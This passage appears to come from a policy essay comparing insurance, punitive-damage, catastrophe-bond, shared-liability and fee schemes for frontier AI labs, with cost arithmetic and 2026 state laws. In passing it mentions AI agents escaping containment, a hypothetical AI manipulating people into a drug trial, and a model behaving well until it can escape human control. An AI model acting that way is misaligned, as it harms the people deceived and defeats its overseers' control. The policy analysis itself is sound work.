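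If an insurer can't tell labs apart and charges them all the same price, careful labs overpay and labs that know they are dangerous get a bargain. The careful labs then drop their coverage, which raises the average risk among those still insured, and the insurer has to raise its price again. Economists call this adverse selection. It could happen quickly in AI because there are only a handful of labs to insure.

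But a lab that knows its systems much better than outsiders do may still be no better at estimating the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI had just strengthened its containment when an agent found a gap in it, and Anthropic admits that it may become worse at measuring how well aligned its models are. Labs also have a reason to believe reassuring estimates, since they want to release their products.

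Nuclear insurers are an encouraging precedent because they seem to have judged the risk of an accident better than the government did. But they could inspect the plants with their own engineers, and an AI insurer would need similar access. The insurer could also compare labs with each other, which no lab can do itself.

An insurer can ask for access as a condition of cover, and it can refuse to pay a lab that hid an important fact. This threat is weak at present because a lab with $132 billion of its own has little reason to fear losing a $300 million policy. If the law required the policy, a lab that refused access might have to stop operating, so the insurer would have a much better chance of seeing the evidence.

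### Would a lab notice the premium?

The $20 million expected payout in the example is tiny for a large lab. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every three hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Real premiums are higher than expected payouts because insurers have expenses and investors want to be paid for tying up their money. Trout puts the typical price of cyber insurance at up to 0.5% of the policy limit. At 0.5%, a $20 billion policy would cost $100 million a year. Trout also assumes that US insurers charge an average of 2–3% across all kinds of cover. At 3%, the policy would cost $600 million a year, enough for a finance department to notice. That is nearly 1% of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic has to pay its suppliers within twelve months.

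The lab's incentive, though, depends on how much of the premium it can save by becoming safer. The $1.5 billion safety programme described earlier would halve the lab's risk. If the $600 million premium also halved, the lab would save $300 million a year, a fifth of the programme's cost. But the premium includes $580 million for expenses, capital and the insurer's uncertainty. If none of that fell, the lab would save only $10 million a year, half of the remaining $20 million.

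An insurer would probably base a lab's premium partly on how careful the lab is and partly on its own uncertainty about the risk. The lab could reduce the charge for uncertainty by giving the insurer better evidence that its models are safe. A high premium might therefore encourage labs to share that evidence even if it did little to make them more careful.

The insurance OpenAI reportedly has would give it almost no financial incentive to reduce risk. Halving a 0.10% risk reduces the expected payout on a $300 million policy by $150,000 a year, less than one experienced engineer's salary.

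### A price as public information

A premium could matter even if the lab could easily afford it. If insurers charged one lab three times as much as another for the same cover, customers, investors and regulators would have reason to ask why. Losing 1% of customer spending would have cost Anthropic about $170 million in the third quarter of 2026, far more than the $20 million expected payout for a whole year.

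However, to show how likely a catastrophe is, the policy would have to cover mainly catastrophic losses. The price of OpenAI's $300 million of cover mainly reflects lawsuits and moderate accidents, because those are enough to use it up. The price of a policy that paid only for losses between $20 billion and $21 billion would reveal more about catastrophes. If it cost $2 million a year, the insurer would be estimating the annual chance of a loss that large at no more than about 0.2%. The market can easily provide $1 billion of cover, so a price could be informative long before insurers could pay the full cost of a disaster. Catastrophe bonds would work in a similar way.

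Using the price to judge a lab's risk has some problems. Insurers don't normally publish what they charge each customer, so the lab would have to disclose the price, either voluntarily or because the law required it. Nobody could check for decades whether a 0.2% estimate was right. The price also includes the insurer's profit and an extra charge for uncertainty, which may depend more on the state of the insurance market than on the lab.

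Differences between labs' premiums are probably more reliable than the level of any one premium, since the same insurer would add a similar margin to each. The differences could still mislead if they mostly reflected which lab was best at filling in forms, as happened in cyber insurance. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from a premium that a lab paid to a captive, an insurer it owns.

### Insurance for businesses that use AI

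CSIS worries instead that American businesses will be slow to adopt AI if they can't insure against its mistakes. Fathom sponsored the CSIS report and developed the idea of licensed organisations that check AI systems, which is one of the report's recommendations. But the demand for insurance seems real. In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

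Specialist insurers have started to sell such cover, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Trout's employer sells policies at the top of that range and requires the customer's AI agents to pass regular outside tests. Abraham and Sharkey expect the market to develop without government help, as cyber insurance did, and they think worries that AI is uninsurable will prove exaggerated.

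The gaps in cover haven't visibly reduced demand for AI. Anthropic earned more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year. But most exclusions are too new to have had much effect, since businesses usually renew their policies once a year.

Even if CSIS is right about adoption, that need not strengthen the case for insuring labs against catastrophes. A hospital with a $50 million policy may feel safer using a model, and its insurer may insist that a doctor check the model's advice. But neither the policy nor the check gives the lab much more reason to prevent a $5 trillion cyberattack. If better insurance leads more businesses to connect their systems to the same few models, a single failure could do more damage.

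## What each proposed scheme would add for a large lab

Ordinary insurance for businesses that use AI does little about catastrophes, as some of its supporters accept. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, lists separate tools for the largest risks, including a mutual owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. Lawyers and insurance researchers have developed several such schemes, which differ in who pays, when they pay, and what a lab can do to pay less.

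The schemes are easier to compare using the lab from the earlier example. It is worth $1 trillion and has a 0.10% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. A safety programme that costs $1.5 billion a year would halve that risk. The programme is worth $500 million a year to the lab and $2.5 billion a year to society. A scheme must therefore add $1 billion a year to the lab's incentive before the lab will pay for the programme, and $2 billion a year to make the lab value safety as highly as society does.

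### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout would require only a few frontier labs to insure, each with at least about $2 billion of liability cover against named catastrophes. The policy could not exclude critical infrastructure failures or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a lab could not buy it from an insurer it owns (a captive). Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate for about $100 million of cover that allows exclusions and captives. The largest companies would meet the broad mandate by insuring themselves, and he expects it to achieve little if anything.

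Commercial insurers probably wouldn't sell the $2 billion policy. Trout gathers from conversations with insurers that a few might cover several hundred million dollars for 6–10% of the policy limit, but he doesn't expect them to offer much more than $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage the labs to form a mutual. If the labs didn't, governments would make insurers set up a joint underwriting association, a pool that has to offer the cover. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual would, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members.

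If the mutual charged labs an annual premium of 10% of the $2 billion limit and halved it for a lab that adopted the safety programme, that lab would save $100 million a year, a fifteenth of what the programme costs. If the premium covered only the expected payout, the lab would save $1 million a year.

So the mutual would have to achieve most of its effect through the conditions it sets. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) want it to enforce standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool money for safety research. All three work for a company that sells AI insurance. Labs could also lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear operators do with their industry bodies.

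The mutual's members might not vote for strict conditions. Suppose five labs own the mutual, and a disaster at any one of them would cost each of the others $100 billion in market value. If all five adopted the same programme, each would gain $500 million a year from its own lower risk and $50 million from the lower risk at each of its four rivals, or $700 million in total. They would agree to a programme that cost each lab $600 million, which none would buy alone, but they would still reject the one that costs $1.5 billion.

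The mutual could do more to encourage precautions that mainly take time. In the earlier example, the lab skipped a month of extra testing because the delay would have lost it $2 billion of business to a rival. If every member had to test for a month, none would lose that business to another member. This is probably the most that insurance can add for a rich lab, and it requires neither a huge policy nor an accurate premium. But it works only if every serious competitor belongs to the mutual, including foreign ones.

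Rivals that meet to agree on standards and delays might also agree on prices, or on ways to keep newcomers out. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout attacks AI companies for seeking immunity from the laws against collusion. Trout answers that insurers are already exempt from much of US federal antitrust law, but not from its ban on boycotts, so a mutual couldn't arbitrarily turn a lab away. That gives a newcomer the right to apply, but the mutual could still set conditions that only a rich lab can afford.

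### Insurers in place of hired auditors

Weil would add compulsory insurance to a scheme proposed in several recent bills. Under these bills, the government would license private companies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether labs meet its safety goals. Each lab would typically choose and pay its own verifier. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated.

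An insurer could employ the same experts a verifier would, and it would lose money if it was too lenient. Weil points out that Underwriters' Laboratories earned its authority while it worked for fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could hurt, so they have reason to demand a safe one. An AI system might harm people who aren't customers and can't put that pressure on the lab.

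A lab would pay its premium yearly, and the insurer would reassess the lab whenever it began a new frontier training run, published a model's weights or went beyond the capabilities it had tested. A lab could pay less by making its models safer or easier to evaluate. The government would only set the minimum cover and supervise the insurers' finances and conduct.

For the $1 trillion lab, $20 billion of cover adds at most $10 million to the value of the safety programme. That limit holds even if the cover starts above the lab's own assets, an arrangement Weil has also suggested. The same cover would add far more for a small lab.

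Weil grants that extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium. If a catastrophe would bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has no more at stake in it than an auditor does. He would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the worst risks. His main reply to the premium problem is that much the same precautions prevent small and large disasters. He cites OpenAI's July accident, which exposed the kind of weak containment that could also lead to a catastrophe.

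That reply is plausible for escapes and model theft. But OpenAI could easily afford the damage in July, so an insurer would have helped only by noticing the weakness.

Competition may also make insurers lenient. Weil argues that an insurer that charges too little will pay for it in claims. Cyber insurers also risked losing money on claims, yet they kept their inspections light to avoid losing customers. If a disaster is expected only once in 1,000 years, an underpriced policy can look profitable for an underwriter's whole career. An insurer still has more reason to be strict than an auditor who risks only a licence and a reputation, particularly if the policy also covers smaller incidents that would expose the insurer's mistakes sooner.

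Trout offers a more encouraging precedent in workplace injury insurance. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into the factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though machinery was improving anyway. Injuries were also common enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked, so the precedent applies better to everyday AI accidents than to catastrophes.

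Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can leave people worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. This worry is reasonable for frequent, minor harm, but it matters less for a catastrophe policy at a leading lab, because even a $600 million premium would be less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate.

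### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's other main proposal could address much larger risks, and it doesn't depend on an insurer. A lab would pay after a near miss, a limited accident that could easily have become a catastrophe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Their losses are limited, but the deception suggests a more capable system might have waited for a chance to do far worse. The jury would award ordinary compensation plus punitive damages based on the disaster the lab had risked.

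In the AXRP interview, Weil gives the example of a release that might carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of human extinction. If a life is valued at about $10 million, as American regulators do, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion and the second $80 billion, counting only the people alive today. If only half of such releases led to a near miss that reached a court, the damages in each case would have to be twice as high.

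After a $5 trillion disaster, the $1 trillion lab would leave $4 trillion unpaid, so punitive damages for near misses would have to make up that amount. If there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster, each would cost the lab $4 billion. With a 0.10% yearly risk of disaster, the lab would have about one near miss a year. If the safety programme also halved the number of near misses, it would save the lab $2 billion a year in damages. Added to the original $500 million, this makes the programme worth $2.5 billion to the lab, the same as its value to society, so the lab would buy it.

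The scheme would add much less if near misses are rare, as Weil acknowledges. With 10 near misses for every disaster, each near miss would have to cost the lab $400 billion. If courts could collect only $10 billion each time, roughly the most Weil thinks an insurance policy would cover, the scheme would add $50 million a year to the lab's incentive instead of $2 billion. A rich lab could pay more than $10 billion from its own money, so the true figure would be between the two. A model that behaved well until it could escape human control might cause no near misses. Weil suggests that governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do with drugs, if there is good reason to expect few warnings.

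Existing law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far such damages can exceed ordinary compensation. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the victims of a near miss had lost $20 million, punitive damages of $4 billion would be 200 times their compensation.

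Trout (2024) adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that juries' estimates would vary so much that labs might prefer to spend their money on lawyers. Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because a lab responds to what it expects to pay on average. This is a good answer for a lab that can survive a few excessive awards, but it doesn't remove the constitutional problem.

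The scheme would also give labs a strong motive to hide accidents. Anthropic told the victims about its models' break-ins, but a lab that expected to pay $4 billion for such an admission might keep quiet. Punitive damages for near misses would therefore require penalties for failing to report that are far above the $1 million limit in California's current law.

### Catastrophe bonds

With a catastrophe bond, investors put up the money before anything goes wrong. Reti and Weil propose in AI Frontiers that labs sponsor bonds similar to those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A separate legal entity would hold the money in safe assets, and the lab would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined disaster happened, the entity would release the money for payouts, and the investors would lose some or all of it.

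The definition of the disaster is the difficult part:

- A court award of damages is an accurate trigger, but victims and investors could wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would release the money quickly. It might not correspond to any real harm, though.
- A threshold for AI losses across the whole industry would avoid disputes about which lab was to blame, but careful labs would share the cost of careless ones.

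Reti and Weil suggest a combined scheme in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court then decides whether the victims receive it.

Reti and Weil estimate that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want a return of 10–14%. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350–500 million of cover in total. Part of each lab's payment would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score for its safety practices. If a better score halved the payment, the lab would save $5 million a year, one three-hundredth of the $1.5 billion programme's cost. They think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years. At $5 billion, the same discount would save each lab $50–70 million.

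An expected loss of 2% a year is also far too high for the $5 trillion disaster in the example. It means losing all the money once in 50 years on average, while the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. So the bonds would mostly cover accidents that a large lab can already pay for, and their price would depend mainly on those accidents.

Investors may also hesitate to buy the bonds because an AI disaster would hit technology shares at the same time. Reti and Weil reply that investors can offset this by betting against those shares. Their answer on who would calculate the index is weaker. One of their suggestions is an industry consortium, which would bring back the conflict of interest that Weil sees in auditors chosen by the labs.

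### Making rival labs pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the other labs would have to pay for any damage that the lab responsible couldn't cover. They would owe nothing in advance. Suppose five labs are worth $1 trillion each, and one of them causes the $5 trillion disaster. It loses everything, and so do the other four, which owe the remaining $4 trillion.

Each lab's incentive to prevent its own disaster stays at $500 million a year, since it can't lose more than its $1 trillion. But each rival now gains $500 million a year if that lab halves its risk, so the safety programme is worth $2.5 billion to the five labs together. If the four rivals contributed $250 million each, the lab could add $500 million and adopt the programme.

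Competitors would probably struggle to agree on this bargain, because each would prefer the others to contribute and none could tell whether its money was well spent without inspecting a rival's security systems. Shared liability alone did little to make American nuclear operators police one another, but they had far less at stake than a lab that could lose $1 trillion.

Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each lab is, using a formula that might include computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Because these figures measure how much a lab does, a lab could reduce its share by training smaller models but not by improving containment. Adding a safety score to the formula would fix this, but the scheme would then depend on measuring safety, just as insurance does.

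The usual objection to shared liability is moral hazard, because a lab may be less careful if its rivals will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that they would pay only after the lab had lost everything. He also considers an exception for a lab that is, for example, close to a major safety breakthrough. A lab that expected the exception would have less to lose, much like a lab that counts on a government bailout. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans, which would preserve some of the lab's incentive to be careful.

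The threat may also be too large for the labs to believe. A government that is reluctant to let one important lab fail would probably not bankrupt all five after a disaster that only one caused. A smaller liability, perhaps $100 billion for each rival, would be more credible and would still bring in $400 billion. Each rival would then gain $50 million a year if the lab halved its risk.

### A fee for risks that nobody can insure

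Under Trout's 2024 proposal, labs would pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain size, to account for harm that neither they nor an insurer could cover. If the $1 trillion lab did one such run a year, the fee for the $4 trillion left uncovered would be $4 billion. Halving the risk would save the lab $2 billion a year, so this scheme too could make it value safety as highly as society does. Unlike punitive damages, the fee would work even if there were no near misses.

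Trout would first ask independent experts and the labs themselves to estimate the risk. To encourage honest answers, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people whose answers are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of the experts put a risk at 1 in 1,000, but on average they expected only 15% to choose that answer, everyone who chose it earns a bonus. People usually expect their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be, so an honest answer gives them the best chance of a bonus. A lab would still want to understate its own risk, so Trout suggests ignoring each lab's answer when setting that lab's fee.

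Weil and Arnold's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) dismiss a tax on AI risk as impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. Trout's survey could reveal what experts believe, but it would reward them for agreeing even if they were all wrong in the same way. But Weil's punitive damages require a jury to estimate much the same risk using only the evidence from one near miss.

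Experts' estimates could also produce a fee so high that it would amount to a ban. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $4,000 trillion. If a single training run accounted for one ten-thousandth of this, the fee would be $400 billion. A government that wanted training to continue would have to discount the experts' estimates, and the size of the discount would be a political decision.

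How the fee varies between labs matters even more for the incentive. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A lab could then save money by training a smaller model, but its safety programme would lower the fee only if experts also rated each lab individually. Trout criticises the old government fee for nuclear plants on these grounds, because it depended on a reactor's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run the reactor more carefully.

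The fees would help pay for safety research, and projects that several labs support would get larger public contributions. Under quadratic financing, the formula Trout borrows, a project that received $1 million from each of four labs would end up with $16 million, while a project that received $4 million from one lab would get no extra money. This addresses the shortage of research that rivals can copy, and it would help even if the fees were badly priced.

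### Direct safety rules

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to help AI companies avoid liability more than accidents. They want governments to start by requiring reports on risks and incidents rather than by writing detailed safety standards, since they admit that regulators, like insurers, don't yet know which safeguards to require.

A rule can have a much larger effect on a rich lab than any premium insurers are likely to charge. If the law barred labs from operating without the $1.5 billion programme, a rich lab would adopt it however unlikely the disaster was. Its rivals would have to do the same, so it wouldn't fall behind.

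However, the rule's value is limited by what the government knows. In the AXRP interview, Weil says he wants a lab that isn't confident in its model to wait, perhaps for six months, until someone invents better tools for checking it. A legislator can't specify those tools in advance. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) therefore rejects the idea that liability should only fill the gaps until regulation arrives. But liability after the event gives the $1 trillion lab only a fifth of society's incentive to prevent the $5 trillion disaster, so it can't replace rules for risks of that size unless punitive damages or a fee makes up the difference.

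Insurance could displace safety rules if governments treated it as a reason to delay them, as Schwarcz and Wolff believe happened with cyber insurance. Trout calls this concern justified and adds that effective private oversight could stop governments from developing their own expertise. Insurers might also lobby against new liability for their customers. Trout replies that a study of the big American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of such influence.

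A legal shield would weaken a lab's incentive to be careful more than insurance would. If passing an audit makes a lab immune from lawsuits, the lab has little financial reason to take precautions that the audit doesn't require. Weil and Arnold therefore oppose giving labs broad immunity in return for measures such as transparency and outside checks. In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests that any new safety law include a clause confirming that people can still sue.

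Building codes show how insurance can support public rules. A model code has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it. CSIS observes that nearly all of these governments do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices accordingly. In nuclear power, the industry's mutual insurer strengthened an inspection system that a powerful regulator already backed. Trout adds that the threat of government intervention can keep private overseers strict.

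Reporting rules are useful under either approach. They would give insurers and regulators the same information about escapes and near misses, and make it harder for a lab to hide an accident from its victims. Rules suit precautions that experts already understand, such as network isolation, but visiting inspectors are more likely to find a fault that no rule anticipated. For the largest labs, the inspectors' power to stop the work matters more than whether an insurer or a regulator sends them.

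### The law in late 2026

State laws on frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The cap is less than a thousandth of what the safety programme costs, so any real incentive comes from publicity and from lawsuits under other laws.

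New York and Illinois have passed laws that add safety duties for large AI developers but do not require them to buy insurance. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, and if the labs choose the auditors, Weil's warning about hired referees will apply to them.

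Weil describes several other attempts to use private verifiers. California's SB 813 would have shielded labs from liability if they met a private body's standards, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut passed a law setting up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help a company in court but not protect it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. As introduced, the bill doesn't require insurance, though Weil thinks an amendment could turn it into an insurance mandate. If it hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Amodei's plan for federal legislation also relies on testing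 and audits rather than insurance.

A federal law could also override what the states have done. Teachout describes AI companies as pushing for a moratorium on state enforcement, while Rubenstein's *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) argues that states should protect their citizens unless Congress acts. Courts could partly introduce punitive damages for near misses without new legislation, but they would have to loosen the present limits. Labs could form a mutual or sponsor catastrophe bonds voluntarily, but the other schemes all need a new law.

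### The schemes side by side

The $1 trillion lab already gains $500 million a year from halving its risk of a $5 trillion disaster. The table shows how much each scheme would add to that gain. The lab buys the $1.5 billion programme once a scheme adds $1 billion.

| Scheme | Added yearly incentive | Dependence on accurate pricing | Effect on a large lab | Effect on a small lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
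| Narrow mandate with a mutual | $1 million to $100 million from the premium | High for the premium, low for the conditions | Mainly through tests and delays that bind all members | None below the frontier; strict conditions could keep newcomers out |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Up to $10 million with $20 billion of cover | High | Small, apart from inspections | Large, if it can afford the premium |
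| Punitive damages for near misses | Up to $2 billion; perhaps $50 million if near misses are rare | Moderate, if juries' errors average out | Potentially large, but with a motive to hide accidents | One award could bankrupt it |
| Catastrophe bonds | About $5 million at first; perhaps $50–70 million later | High, through the safety index | Very small | Larger relative to its assets, but costly |
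| Shared residual liability | None for its own risk; up to $500 million for each rival that could help reduce it | Moderate, to divide the bill fairly | A strong reason to watch rivals | Richer labs would watch it, but it could owe money for their disasters |
| Government fee | Up to $2 billion if experts rate each lab; none for the programme if the fee depends only on compute | Very high | Potentially large; a ban if the estimates are extreme | None below the size threshold; possibly unaffordable above it |
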